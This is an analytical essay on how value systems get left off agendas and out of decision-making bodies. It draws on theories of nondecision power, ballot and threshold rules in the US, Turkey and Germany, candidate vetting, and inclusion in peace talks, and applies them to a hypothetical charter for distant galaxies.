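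## Value systems that nobody proposes

Gatekeepers can reject only the value systems that someone proposes, so a value system can be left off the agenda without anyone rejecting it. Suppose the organisers of a charter for distant galaxies invite proposals from everyone, and nobody proposes leaving the galaxies wild. Perhaps nobody wants that. But some people may want it and keep quiet because they expect ridicule, and others might have wanted it if they had ever heard anyone suggest it.

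### The second and third faces of power

In the 1950s and 1960s, many American political scientists measured power by studying decisions. For *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl examined decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. He recorded whose proposals were adopted, whose failed, and who vetoed other people's proposals. Different people were influential in each area, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Dahl and those who agreed with him became known as pluralists. Their method could not detect power over issues that never came up for decision.

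In 1960 E. E. Schattschneider called organisation "the mobilization of bias", because every way of organising politics brings some conflicts into the open and suppresses others. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used this idea in 1962 to argue that power has two faces. One is getting one's way in decisions, and the other is limiting decisions to safe issues.

Bachrach and Baratz called the second face of power nondecision-making. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they say that it occurs when dominant values, accepted rules, power relations or force prevent a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. This differs from deciding not to act, because nobody in charge has to consider the grievance. Their example comes from a study of a small town called Springdale, where school administrators kept serious complaints to themselves even though no one had ruled against them.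 The administrators knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that few of its leaders were professionals, and that it traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote.

In *Power* (1974, revised 2005), Steven Lukes argues that this account still misses the most effective kind of power. He describes a third dimension, in which the powerful shape what other people believe and want, so that no grievance forms. People may accept their position because they can't imagine an alternative, or because they think it natural or divinely ordained.

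| | What happens to preservationism | What an investigator can find |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Preservationists apply and a gatekeeper turns them down | An application and a refusal |
| Nondecision | People want wilderness but do not apply | Private complaints and reasons for silence |
| Third dimension | People never come to want wilderness | No complaint |

Bachrach and Baratz blurred the first distinction in a 1970 book by defining a nondecision as any decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. By that definition, a committee that buries a petition also makes a nondecision. The older, narrower meaning is more useful for finding missing value systems, because someone who is openly refused can at least complain.

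### Gary and East Chicago

The best-known attempt to measure nondecisions is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes discusses at length. Crenson asked why some American cities took up the issue of air pollution much later than others. He first showed that neither pollution levels nor social make-up could fully explain the difference.

He then compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, Gary and East Chicago, which had similar populations and equally dirty air. Both are in northern Lake County, which the Encyclopedia of Chicago lists among the most polluted districts of the Chicago area in the 1960s. East Chicago acted to control its air pollution in 1949, when it had several steel companies and no strong party organisation. Gary did not act until 1962. It had a strong party organisation and a single dominant employer, US Steel, which had built the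 city.

Crenson concluded that US Steel had delayed regulation mostly by doing nothing. For years people did not raise the issue of air pollution because they anticipated how the company would react. When activists did raise it, US Steel's executives agreed that air pollution was terrible but would neither support nor oppose an ordinance. One activist recalled wishing for a fight, because then "something might have been accomplished". The issue finally reached the political agenda largely because the state or federal government threatened to act, and even then US Steel influenced the content of the ordinance without openly campaigning over it.

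Two cities are too few to separate the effect of the company from that of the party, so Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. A strong party generally made it less likely too, since clean air benefits everyone a little and gives party leaders few favours to hand out. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party made pollution more likely to become an issue. If this pattern held in Gary, the party is a poor explanation for the delay, which strengthens the case that US Steel caused it.

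Crenson also found that attention to one issue could crowd out another. Where business and industrial development was a local concern, people tended to ignore dirty air.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim about what Gary's residents wanted. Lukes says it is reasonable to suppose that people would rather not be poisoned, but he assumes that cleaner air would not have put them out of work. In a city with one main employer, residents had good reason to fear that it would. Some may have knowingly put up with smoke in return for wages. Lukes conceded in the second edition that his original essay had treated people as having a single set of interests, when their interests often conflict.

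Evidence suggests that this worry influenced officials in the area. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) quotes Carl Weigand, a pollution control chief, who said in 1969 that a company could sometimes avoid enforcement of pollution rules just by calling a councilman and mentioning that it could move. Under Bachrach and Baratz's definition, giving in to such a threat is a response to power even when it is the sensible choice. But Weigand was describing hints that companies actually made, which differ from a reputation that influences officials without any hint.

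Late regulation can also have different causes. In *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, Szymanski (2025) asks why Ohio, a pioneer, fell behind New Jersey after the Second World War, although both states were heavily industrialised and worried about staying competitive. She looks for an explanation in the institutions each state had inherited. A city may regulate late because its agencies are weak, even if nobody is afraid to complain.

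### Silence in an Appalachian valley

John Gaventa looked for the third dimension in the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area in Kentucky and Tennessee. According to *Extending Gaventa*, one multinational corporation, the American Association, held most of the valley's land and coal. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), Gaventa asked why people living with such inequality did not rebel. He argued that corporate control had kept some issues and voices out of politics for generations, and that in extreme cases people came to accept and even defend an unjust situation.

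The anthropologist James Scott objected in 1990 that Gaventa might have overlooked resistance that people hid from researchers and local elites. If Scott was right, the valley was an example of the second face of power, because people had grievances and concealed them. An outsider who hears no complaints can't easily tell whether people have no grievances or are hiding them.

### The dispute over evidence

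The pluralist Nelson Polsby argued in 1963 that nobody can study what does not happen, because every event has infinitely many alternatives. For example, the galaxy charter omits any plan to arrange the stars as a chessboard, but nobody would say that plan was suppressed. Polsby was willing to study outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted but did not get, but he objected to outside observers deciding which missing outcomes were important when the residents did not care about them.

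Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, adds that much of the data needed to study nondecisions is hard or impossible to collect. He also sees a danger of circular reasoning. If a theory predicts that poor people will demand redistribution and they don't, its supporters can say that power silenced poor people, but the theory might be wrong about what they want.

Bachrach and Baratz replied that although a nondecision is invisible, the grievance and the bias that suppresses it can both be observed. They conceded that an investigator who finds no open or hidden grievance must presume that people agree with the existing order. Lukes rejected that presumption because power that is hard to prove may still exist. But he accepted that anyone who alleges such power must justify the claims that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently and that some identifiable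 mechanism prevented them.

Comparing similar cities, as Crenson did, is one way to support the first claim. Evidence of anticipated reactions, like that from Springdale, can support the second. But people also keep quiet when they expect to lose a fair vote, so this evidence needs careful reading. Bachrach and Baratz themselves noted that the mobilisation of bias can benefit a clear majority. An advocate who expects to be heard and then defeated is in a different position from one who expects ridicule or the loss of a job.

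Investigators can also observe what people do when a barrier is removed. Lukes points to how Czechs reacted when political controls were relaxed in 1968, and to members of India's lowest castes who converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism because these religions preached equality. He also cites lower castes that adopted Brahmin customs to raise their status. The conversions are better evidence than the adoption of Brahmin customs, because a group that tries to rise within a hierarchy may still accept it.

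*Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – Revisited* (Gaventa 2018) describes two organisations that grew out of small groups in places under tight corporate control and spread across Tennessee and Kentucky. They emerged from research by activists who documented how unequally land was owned. This fits the idea that ignorance had been a barrier, but the activists may also have persuaded people to want something new. The decline of coal did not remove every barrier. *Power and Just Transitions* (Gaventa and Schwartzman) finds that new forms of power emerged in the valley while old ones remained.

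### A test for missing value systems

Anyone who claims that a value system was kept off an agenda should name the value system, the people who hold or would hold it, and the suspected barrier. This answers Polsby's objection by ruling out an endless list of missing options. They should also say in advance what evidence would count against the claim, so they can't explain every result as suppression.

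| Evidence | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar groups without the barrier | People there propose the value system more often | People there propose it just as rarely |
| Reasons for silence | Supporters expected punishment, ridicule or no hearing | Supporters felt free to speak but had other priorities |
| Removal of the barrier | People who had been silent begin to propose it | Nothing changes, or it spreads equally fast where the barrier remains |

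None of these three kinds of evidence is strong alone. Similar groups may differ in some unnoticed way, people may misremember why they kept quiet, and a new demand may come from a new campaign. The claim is much more credible when all three support it.

The test does not require intent to harm. In Lukes's view, a drug company exercises power over the people its product harms if it could have discovered the dangers, but cigarette companies did not exercise such power over smokers before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By the same standard, organisers are answerable for omitting a value system they could have found by asking, but not for omitting one that nobody has thought of yet. *Nobody to shoot*, by a critic of Lukes, argues that studies of power should also examine social structures that place significant, unequal and remediable limits on freedom. For someone designing a charter,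 whether a barrier can be removed matters more than who is to blame for it.

### Values with few articulate advocates

Some value systems have many adherents, few of whom write proposals. Someone may feel strongly that humanity should leave other worlds alone but never have turned that feeling into a plan for a galaxy. If the organisers accept only written plans, they will mostly hear from people who already argue about the long-term future.

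The test can work well here because organisers can vary their own procedure. They could ask half of a random sample how humanity should use distant galaxies, and ask the other half what, if anything, should happen to those galaxies. If 1 per cent of the first group and 12 per cent of the second suggested leaving the galaxies wild, the wording of the first question probably kept the idea out, much as discussion of industrial development displaced the issue of air pollution in the cities Crenson studied. Interviews could show whether people in the first group had wanted to leave the galaxies wild but thought the question excluded that answer.

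The same method would suit public consultations about AI. Researchers could repeat Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI exercise with different opening statements to see whether the organisers' original statements had discouraged some kinds of proposal.

The experiment cannot fully distinguish hidden preferences from new ones. Some people in the second group may have thought of wilderness only because the words "if anything" suggested it. The organisers could let them hear the case for settlement and ask again a month later. A preference that lasts is more than a passing reaction, but the question may still have created it.

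If every society shares the same blind spot, an investigator has no society without it to use as a comparison. Crenson could compare 51 cities, but humanity may decide only once how to divide space. The investigator would then have to rely on people's reasons for staying silent, which people who never formed a preference can't provide.

### Beings that cannot speak for themselves

Animals and minds that do not exist yet cannot submit proposals under any procedure, so their silence is not evidence of a barrier. Whether they should count as claimants is a separate question. The test can still show whether something has kept humans from speaking for them. If delegates who care about wild animals say they kept quiet for fear of looking foolish, and such delegates speak up where ballots are secret, that is evidence of a nondecision against those delegates.

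It is harder to show that the animals' own interests were kept off the agenda. Lukes holds that it is up to people to identify their own real interests, by choosing freely and independently of those with power over them. An animal can make some choices like this, such as leaving a cage when the door opens, but we could not learn from them whether it would want humans to fill a thousand planets with wildlife. The deep ecologists and the animal welfarists in Tomasik's example could both claim to speak for wild animals, and no evidence about who was silenced would settle which of them is right.

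Crenson faced a milder form of this problem. He admitted that he was relying on his own opinion about the value of human life when he claimed that Gary's residents had an interest in clean air. Hardly anyone would dispute that opinion, and few would deny that an animal in agony has an interest in relief. It is much more controversial whether animals that don't exist yet have an interest in coming into existence, and an investigator who assumes an answer is doing what Polsby warned against.

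Lukes's test, which asks what someone would have wanted if nobody had shaped their desires, fails completely for minds whose makers choose their preferences. Suppose hedonists fill a galaxy with blissful minds designed to approve of the charter under which they were created. Without the hedonists these minds would not exist, so there is nothing they would have wanted instead.

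## Ballot access, vetting and electoral thresholds

Value systems that do have advocates may still fail to win a seat. Elections have long had formal rules that keep competitors out. Signature requirements, fees and official vetting remove some candidates before anyone votes, and electoral thresholds deny seats to parties with too small a share of the vote. Governments say these rules keep ballots short, parliaments workable or democracy safe, but the politicians who write the rules often benefit from them.

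### Signatures and fees

A signature requirement makes a new party show some support before it appears on the ballot. It deters frivolous candidates, but requiring many signatures or setting an early deadline can also stop serious ones.

In 1968 Ohio required a new party to collect signatures equal to 15 per cent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Supporters of George Wallace, a former governor of Alabama who was running for president, founded a party in January and collected more than 450,000 signatures in six months, exceeding the 433,100 required. Ohio still kept the party off the ballot because the deadline had been 7 February, nine months before the election. In *Williams v. Rhodes* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Ohio's election laws, taken together, were unconstitutional. Wallace later won about 467,000 votes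 in Ohio, slightly more than the number of signatures the state had required.

The small Socialist Labor Party challenged the same laws but asked for emergency relief several days after Wallace's party did. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official report (1968), a justice denied the request because the party had moved too slowly, and the party stayed off the ballot that year.

Three years later, in *Jenness v. Fortson* (1971), the US Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law that required signatures from 5 per cent of eligible voters. The Court distinguished Georgia's law from Ohio's laws, which had come close to giving the Republicans and Democrats "a complete monopoly". Georgia's deadline was not as early, its voters could sign more than one petition, and two candidates for statewide office had recently qualified. The rule has been much harder to meet in smaller districts. A federal appeals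 court upheld it again in 2022, although no third-party candidate for the US House of Representatives had met it since Georgia adopted it in 1943.

Filing fees screen candidates by money rather than support. In 1972, the US Supreme Court struck down Texas primary filing fees of up to $8,900, which a popular candidate without rich backers might have been unable to pay.

### Turkey's 10 per cent rule

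An electoral threshold is the minimum share of the vote that a party needs to win any seats. The usual justification is that a parliament full of small parties may be unable to keep a government in office. Turkey had a series of fragile coalitions in the 1970s. The military rulers who took power in the 1980 coup introduced a national threshold of 10 per cent, the highest in Europe, in the name of stability, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey reduces election threshold to 7 percent*.

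The European Court of Human Rights described the effects of Turkey's electoral threshold in *Yumak and Sadak v. Turkey* (2008). In 2002 only the conservative AKP and the centre-left CHP passed the threshold, out of 18 parties. The nationalist MHP missed it that year but passed it in 2007.

| | Votes in 2002 | Seats in 2002 | Votes in 2007 | Seats in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKP | 34.26% | 363 | 46.58% | 341 |
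| CHP | 19.4% | 178 | 20.88% | 112 |
| MHP | 8.36% | 0 | 14.27% | 71 |
| Votes for candidates who won no seat | 45.3% | | 13.1% | |

In 2002 the AKP won 66 per cent of the 550 seats with about a third of the votes. Five years later its vote share rose by 12 points but it lost 22 seats, mainly because a third party had entered parliament. Under a high threshold, a party's strength in parliament can depend more on which rivals fall below the threshold than on its own support.

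Mehmet Yumak and Resul Sadak stood in 2002 for DEHAP, a party with strong Kurdish support, in the south-eastern province of Şırnak. DEHAP won 45.95 per cent of the vote there but only 6.22 per cent nationally, which was below the national threshold, so it won no seats. The AKP took two of the province's three seats with 14.05 per cent, and an independent took the third with 9.69 per cent.

The two men argued that the threshold violated the right to free elections. The court rejected their claim by 13 votes to 4. It considered a 10 per cent threshold excessive in general, but thought that Turkey's recent crises had contributed to the 2002 result and that parties had found ways around the rule. A small party could place its candidates on a larger party's list or run them as independents, who were exempt from the threshold. In 2007, more than 20 pro-Kurdish and allied independents won seats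 with about 2.23 per cent of the national vote.

The four dissenting judges replied that a rule cannot be justified by its purpose if it is tolerable only because parties evade it. If small parties enter parliament anyway, the threshold no longer prevents fragmentation and merely handicaps them during the campaign. The dissenters also doubted that Turkey needed the rule for stability, citing Zimbron's *The Unappreciated Margin* (2007). The country's history supports them, since the 1965 and 1969 elections produced stable majorities without the 10 per cent threshold, while those of 1991, 1995 and 1999 led to coalitions despite it.

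In 2022 the AKP and the MHP, by then allies, reduced the threshold to 7 per cent. The Venice Commission and OSCE/ODIHR's *Joint Opinion on the Amendments to the Electoral Legislation* (2022) welcomed the reduction but criticised the process. Parliament passed the law within a few weeks, without a public consultation. The law also changed the allocation of seats in a way that hurt small parties in alliances. Kurdpress' *Turkey lowers parliamentary election threshold to 7 percent* noted that the MHP had fallen below 10 per cent in the polls. According to Al-Monitor's *Turkey revises election law in risky bid to block breakaway conservatives* (2022), many people saw the change as an attempt to divide the opposition. Both motives are plausible, since a lower threshold could protect a weak ally and tempt opposition parties to run separately. The MHP won just over 10 per cent in 2023.

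### Germany's 9,529 missing votes

Germany adopted a 5 per cent threshold after the Second World War, partly because many people blamed the collapse of the Weimar Republic on its fragmented parliament. In February 2025 the BSW, a new party that combined left-wing economic policies with limits on immigration, won 4.981 per cent. According to taz's *BSW-Wahlbeschwerde abgelehnt*, it fell 9,529 votes short, and the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats have a joint majority only because it did. Those two parties won about 45 per cent of the vote and 328 of 630 seats.

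The BSW demanded a recount, claiming that officials had overlooked some of its votes and credited others to Bündnis Deutschland, a small party with a similar name listed next to it on the ballot. Corrections between the provisional and final results had already given the BSW 4,277 more votes, according to taz's *BSW-Eilanträge abgelehnt*.

Under German law, such complaints go to the newly elected parliament, the Bundestag, before any court can consider them. The Federal Constitutional Court saw no obvious reason why the Bundestag had waited until 26 June to elect its review committee, according to a BSW statement in Table.Media that quotes the court. The Bundestag refused a recount on 18 December 2025, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Bundesverfassungsgericht lehnt BSW-Wahlbeschwerde ab*. The court then unanimously dismissed the BSW's complaint in an order published in November 2026, almost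 21 months after the election.

The court held that a complaint must describe a specific error that could have changed the distribution of seats, and that a close result does not lower this standard (Berliner Zeitung, *BSW scheitert mit Beschwerde zur Bundestagswahl*). It did not say that the count was correct. The BSW had extrapolated from 50 recounted districts, but about 80 per cent of the data came from a single state. It also submitted voters' statements about 146 missing votes, which were too late and too few to matter. Its founder, Sahra Wagenknecht, replied that nobody could produce better evidence without access to the ballots.

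The court had good reasons to distrust the extrapolation. The weaker part of the procedure is that members of parliament made the first decision, and some of them would have lost their seats or their majority if the BSW had entered parliament. Martin Plum, a Christian Democrat, wants to let complainants go straight to the court, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Mohla svrhnout Merze*. The BSW has proposed an automatic recount whenever the margin is less than 0.1 per cent, so that nobody would have to decide whether a complaint justified one.

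Wagenknecht also accused the judges of protecting the parties that had appointed them. But according to Berliner Zeitung's report on the BSW's reaction, each house of parliament elects half of the judges by a two-thirds majority, so a governing coalition with a narrow majority cannot choose them alone.

### The threshold in a small assembly

Having few seats can give an assembly an electoral threshold even if no rule sets one. Under the D'Hondt method, which Turkey uses, officials divide each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give the seats to the parties with the highest results. With *M* seats, a party needs more than 1/(*M* + 1) of the vote to be guaranteed a seat.

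To see why, suppose a party has a share *v* of the vote, which is also its first result. Its rivals can keep it from winning a seat only if they have *M* results at least as high as *v*. A rival needs at least *k* × *v* of the vote to have *k* such results, so the rivals together need at least *M* × *v*. They have only 1 − *v*, which is too little if *v* is greater than 1/(*M* + 1).

This share is about 1 per cent with 100 seats and 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent, with ten. Suppose someone gives 91 per cent credence to hedonism and 9 per cent to preservationism, and uses the D'Hondt method to fill a moral parliament of ten delegates. Dividing 91 by ten gives 9.1, which is more than 9, so the hedonists get all ten delegates.

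Smaller theories can lose even more in total. If hedonism has 55 per cent of the credence and ten other theories have 4.5 per cent each, hedonism again gets every delegate, because its tenth result, 5.5, is still above 4.5. With a joint list, the other ten would have 45 per cent and get four delegates, but they would have to agree on whom to send.

A theory with less than 9.1 per cent can still win a seat if its rivals are divided. If hedonism's 91 per cent is split among seven schools with 13 per cent each, preservationism gets a delegate. The designer can also switch to dividing by 1, 3, 5 and so on, as Germany does, which gives preservationism one delegate even against united hedonists. Newberry and Ord's larger chamber would also help theories with low credence, as would giving each theory one delegate whose vote is weighted by the theory's credence.

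### Vetting candidates and banning parties

In Iran, the Guardian Council decides who may run for president, for parliament and for the Assembly of Experts, which chooses the Supreme Leader and can dismiss him. The Leader appoints the council's six clerics. Parliament elects its six lawyers from a list drawn up by the head of the judiciary, whom the Leader also appoints. The Leader's appointees therefore help decide who may join the body that supervises him. The official purpose of the vetting is to ensure that candidates are competent and loyal to the Islamic Republic. In 2021 the council approved seven of the 592 people who had registered to run for president, and turnout fell from 73 per cent in 2017 to about 49 per cent.

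China's government overhauled Hong Kong's elections in 2021 so that only "patriots" could hold office. A committee of officials and government appointees now vets every candidate, drawing on advice from the city's national security committee and police. Candidates also need nominations from an Election Committee that Beijing's supporters dominate. The reform cut the share of directly elected seats in the legislature from half to 20 of 90. Turnout fell from 58 per cent in 2016 to 30 per cent at the election in December 2021, though the loss of elected seats and the arrest of opposition politicians probably contributed alongside the vetting.

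Hong Kong's vetting committee approved 153 of 154 candidates for that election, but the main pro-democracy parties had not put anyone forward. Like the residents of Gary who did not complain about smoke, potential candidates could anticipate the response. A count of rejections would therefore make Hong Kong's system look far more open than Iran's.

Courts in some democracies can ban whole parties. In Germany, only the Federal Constitutional Court can do this, so election officials may not reject a party because they think it unconstitutional (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025).

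| | Iran | Hong Kong | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Guardian Council | Officials and government appointees | Constitutional Court, by a two-thirds majority |
| Ground for exclusion | Lack of competence or loyalty | Lack of allegiance | Working to abolish the democratic order, with some chance of success |
| Independent review | None | None if the decision follows the national security committee's advice | European Court of Human Rights |

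Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has banned only two parties, a neo-Nazi one in 1952 and the Communists in 1956. In 2017 it found that another far-right party, the NPD, had unconstitutional aims but refused to ban it, because the party had no realistic prospect of achieving them.

### Telling protection from self-protection

The best argument for excluding a party is that it would abolish elections if it won, so voters could not later correct their mistake. But someone has to predict what the party would do, and its rivals benefit from a pessimistic prediction. Germany's procedure reduces this danger by requiring evidence in court and agreement from most of the judges. In Iran, the people making the prediction depend on the ruler whose power is at stake.

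The argument that thresholds help produce workable majorities depends on what the assembly does. Germany's constitutional court struck down thresholds for the country's European Parliament elections in 2011 and 2014, partly because that parliament, unlike the Bundestag, does not have to keep a government in office. Neither would a meeting held once to divide galaxies. Its organisers might still worry that too many delegates would slow agreement, but small value systems could share a delegate instead of losing their votes.

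Fixed criteria prevent officials from favouring one applicant over another, but they do not stop incumbents from choosing criteria that suit them. Turkey's 10 per cent rule was precise and applied to every party. In a later case at the European Court of Human Rights, dissenting judges warned that a minimum level of support can be "objective in appearance only". An appeal also helps little if it goes back to the people who made the decision, or if judges can check only whether officials applied the rule correctly.

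Judicial review of the electoral rule itself gives more protection. In 2023 Germany's governing parties abolished an exception that let a party with less than 5 per cent of the vote keep its full share of seats if it won at least three constituencies. Two opposition parties stood to lose. In 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled that the threshold was unconstitutional without a safeguard of this kind and restored the exception until parliament passed a new law.

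Even so, giving the decision to a court is not enough. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved DEHAP's predecessors, HEP in 1993 and HADEP in 2003, and its successor, the DTP, in 2009. Turkish law barred parties from claiming that the country had ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities, so a party could break the law just by naming the people it wanted to represent.

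## Who is invited to peace talks and constitutional conventions

Peace talks and constitutional conventions often begin without generally accepted rules, whereas election officials and courts apply rules a state already has. Someone must therefore choose the participants before anyone can agree on a fair way to choose them. Convening power is the ability to call the meeting and get the important parties to attend. Negotiations over space would start in much the same position, since no existing law specifies which value systems are entitled to take part.

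### Assemblies that ignored their conveners

Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, points out that an assembly that writes a constitution usually has two creators, one that convenes it and one that selects the delegates. In 1787 the Continental Congress called the convention in Philadelphia, and the state legislatures chose nearly all the delegates. In 1789 Louis XVI called the Estates General, and the clergy, the nobility and the commoners (the Third Estate) each chose their own. Both creators may try to limit what the assembly does. Elster calls limits set before it meets "upstream constraints". "Downstream constraints" arise because another body must ratify the text.

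| Assembly | Condition from outside | What the assembly did |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 1787 | Only propose changes to the existing Articles of Confederation | Wrote a new constitution |
| Philadelphia, 1787 | Get the approval of every state | Required the approval of nine states |
| Paris, 1789 | Vote by estate | Voted by head |
| Paris, 1789 | Give the king an absolute veto over laws | Let him only delay laws |
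| West Germany, 1949 | Hold a referendum on the text | Sent it to the state legislatures |
| West Germany, 1949 | Leave most powers to the states | Resisted some of the Allies' demands |

Louis XVI gave the commoners as many delegates to the Estates-General of 1789 as the clergy and nobility combined. This did not help them if each estate cast one vote, because the other two could outvote them two to one. If each delegate had a vote, the commoners needed only a few defectors from the other estates for a majority. The delegates later settled on one vote each, against the instructions many of them had brought.

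Elster thinks the conveners' defeat in Philadelphia and Paris was predictable. A regime usually calls a constitutional convention because it is failing, and delegates have little reason to obey the regime they have come to replace. The Western powers that occupied Germany were in a much stronger position, and more of their conditions survived. Even so, the German delegates used the communist takeover in Prague in 1948 to argue that a referendum would help communist propaganda, and they exploited disagreements among the Allies.

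An assembly that breaks free of its convener's control may still serve its own members' interests. Every constitution-making assembly in post-communist Eastern Europe was also the ordinary parliament, and Elster found that most of them kept the executive weak and gave parliament wide powers to amend the constitution. The pattern has exceptions, including the strong constitutional courts that several assemblies created. But it suggests that delegates writing a charter for distant galaxies might also use it to give themselves a lasting role.

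### Bonn without the Taliban

In November 2001, while American and allied Afghan forces were still fighting the Taliban, the United Nations brought four Afghan factions together near Bonn to agree on a new government. According to Conciliation Resources' *Lessons from Bonn*, the United States implicitly insisted that the Taliban be excluded, because it saw them as part of the terrorist threat and wrongly assumed they had been permanently defeated. Afghan civil society groups held a parallel event nearby but had no formal access to the talks.

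The factions agreed within nine days. They argued bitterly over ministries, but they had a common enemy and did not need terms it could accept. They also agreed to widen participation in stages, through a constitutional assembly and then elections. Both took place, but the factions from Bonn had entrenched themselves in power, and by the middle of the decade the Taliban were waging an insurgency. Lakhdar Brahimi, the UN envoy who ran the talks, said in 2002 that the Taliban "were not a possible partner". By 2006 he was calling the failure to invite them "our original sin".

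Masoom Stanekzai, who later led the Afghan government's peace negotiations, told a panel at the United States Institute of Peace that excluding the Taliban from the 2001 Bonn conference had squandered a unique opportunity. The Pak Institute for Peace Studies cites later evidence that Taliban leaders had been in touch with Hamid Karzai, whom the conference chose as interim leader, about a peaceful transition. However, Global Observatory's *The Bonn II Process* (2011) argues that including the Taliban was not feasible at the time. Conciliation Resources argues that the Bonn agreement reflected the logic of the American "war on terror" more than it caused the later fighting.

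Inviting the Taliban would have achieved little while American forces were hunting them. The better criticism concerns the following months, when the Taliban were weak and an offer would have had little downside. In early 2002, the United Nations proposed reaching out to Taliban members who might join the political process, but *A New Path for Afghanistan* reports that the proposal made no progress.

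When the United States later negotiated directly with the Taliban in Doha, the Afghan government had no seat, because the Taliban refused to talk to it. Stanekzai believes this deprived the government of legitimacy. The United States and the Taliban signed a deal in 2020, and the Taliban took Kabul the next year. Each list of participants suited what the United States wanted at the time, first to defeat the Taliban and later to withdraw its troops.

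### Spoilers and the price of a seat

Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, sets out his theory of spoilers, first published in 1997. Spoilers are leaders and parties who think a peace threatens their power, worldview or interests and use violence to undermine it. Outside spoilers are not part of the agreement, because others excluded them or because they refused to join. Inside spoilers sign it and then break it, often while pretending to comply.

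Stedman argues that the right response depends on what a spoiler wants. A limited spoiler has specific aims, such as recognition or security for its followers, and the other parties can bring it into the peace process by meeting those aims. A greedy spoiler demands more whenever it risks little by doing so, so the others must also restrain it. A total spoiler wants all the power and will not change its mind, so the others can only defeat or marginalize it.

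His cases include disasters of both kinds. In Angola, the rebel movement UNITA signed a peace agreement in 1991, lost the election in 1992 and went back to war, and about 300,000 people died. In Rwanda, Hutu extremists outside the Arusha peace agreement rejected it and began a genocide that killed more than 800,000 people. The United Nations had pressed Rwanda's president to carry out the agreement by threatening to withdraw its peacekeepers, but the threat also encouraged the extremists, who wanted the peacekeepers gone.

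The theory is easier to apply once a party has shown how far it will go. Before then, a total spoiler has reason to pose as a limited one, and negotiators who dislike a group can justify excluding it by calling it a total spoiler. A convener of talks about space who could use this label would have the same discretion as officials who bar a party for what it might do in power.

Inviting parties because of the damage they could do also creates a bad incentive. The political scientist Barnett Rubin recommends trying to include every party that could disrupt a settlement. This is sensible for stopping a war, but it makes the ability to cause harm a qualification for a seat. At Bonn, armed factions negotiated while civil society groups waited at another venue. By the same standard, a value system whose followers could sabotage the first launches would get an invitation, while advocates for animals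 might not.

### Measuring the effect of inclusion

Researchers can't repeat the Bonn talks with more participants, so they compare many peace processes. Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, studied 82 peace agreements from 40 internal conflicts between 1989 and 2004. She counted peace as broken when fighting between a government and a rebel group killed at least 25 people in a year, and she looked separately at groups that had and hadn't signed.

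In conflicts with several rebel groups, leaving at least one out of the agreement raised the overall risk of renewed fighting by 84 per cent. However, it had no significant effect on whether the signatories kept the peace with each other, even when the excluded groups went on fighting. In the Philippines, for example, the government and the Moro National Liberation Front kept to their 1996 settlement while two other groups fought on. Nilsson argues that this is because the signatories already expected trouble from the excluded groups when they decided to sign.

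These results support the view that excluded parties may keep fighting while the agreement holds among those who signed it. The 84 per cent figure is less certain than the general pattern, because it loses statistical significance when Nilsson measures the number of parties differently. The study includes only conflicts that produced an agreement, so it can't show whether a partial deal is better than none.

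Civil society groups, such as religious associations, trade unions and women's organisations, rarely have armies. *Anchoring the Peace* (Nilsson, 2012) is the first statistical study of whether including them helps peace last. According to Conciliation Resources, 28 of 83 agreements included civil society, and in those the risk of peace breaking down between the signatories was 64 per cent lower. Nilsson controlled for economic development and the length and intensity of each conflict.

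Civil society may mostly be included in talks where peace is already likely. Suppose there are 50 easy conflicts, in which 80 per cent of agreements last, and 50 hard ones, in which 40 per cent do. Suppose also that civil society has no effect on whether agreements last, but takes part in most of the easy cases and few of the hard ones.

| Agreements | Easy conflicts | Hard conflicts | Agreements that last |
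|---|---|---|---|
| With civil society | 40 | 10 | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Without civil society | 10 | 40 | 24 of 50 (48%) |

A researcher who could not tell easy conflicts from hard ones would conclude that inclusion cuts the risk of failure from 52 to 28 per cent. Nilsson's controls reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because no dataset records how willing the leaders were to compromise. Her definition of inclusion adds to the problem because it covers agreements that only promised civil society a later role, and leaders who trust each other may find such promises easier to make.

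The bias could also run the other way. Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* models governments that decide whether to share power based on how serious the threat of violence is. If leaders include others mainly when that threat is serious, the inclusive cases may be those where peace is harder to keep, and simply comparing them with other cases would understate the benefit of inclusion.

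### Seats without influence

*Can Inclusive Peace Processes Work?* (Paffenholz, 2015) reports on a comparison of 40 peace and constitutional negotiations between 1990 and 2013, based on detailed case studies by more than 30 researchers. Negotiators reached and carried out agreements much more often when the additional participants had real influence, and the number of participants alone made less difference. Only one process with many influential participants ended without an agreement, although mediators often fear that including more participants will prevent agreement.

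The case studies show how participants can have seats but little power. In Somalia's 2001 peace process, women had a quota on all six committees, but a leadership body of male clan elders had to approve every committee decision. In almost all the national dialogues, a small group of people who were already powerful made the final decisions. Kenya's civil society groups had no seats at the main table in 2008, but they got most of their demands into the agreements by lobbying the negotiators with short joint recommendations.

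Influence is harder to measure than attendance. A researcher who knows that an agreement succeeded may be more inclined to call its participants influential, and conflicts that are easier to resolve may both give newcomers more influence and produce better results. Cuhadar and Druckman (2024), in *Let the people speak!*, studied 50 peace agreements and found that, of the ways to include civil society, only commissions with inclusive membership helped to explain where peace lasted, perhaps because these commissions continue their work after the signing.

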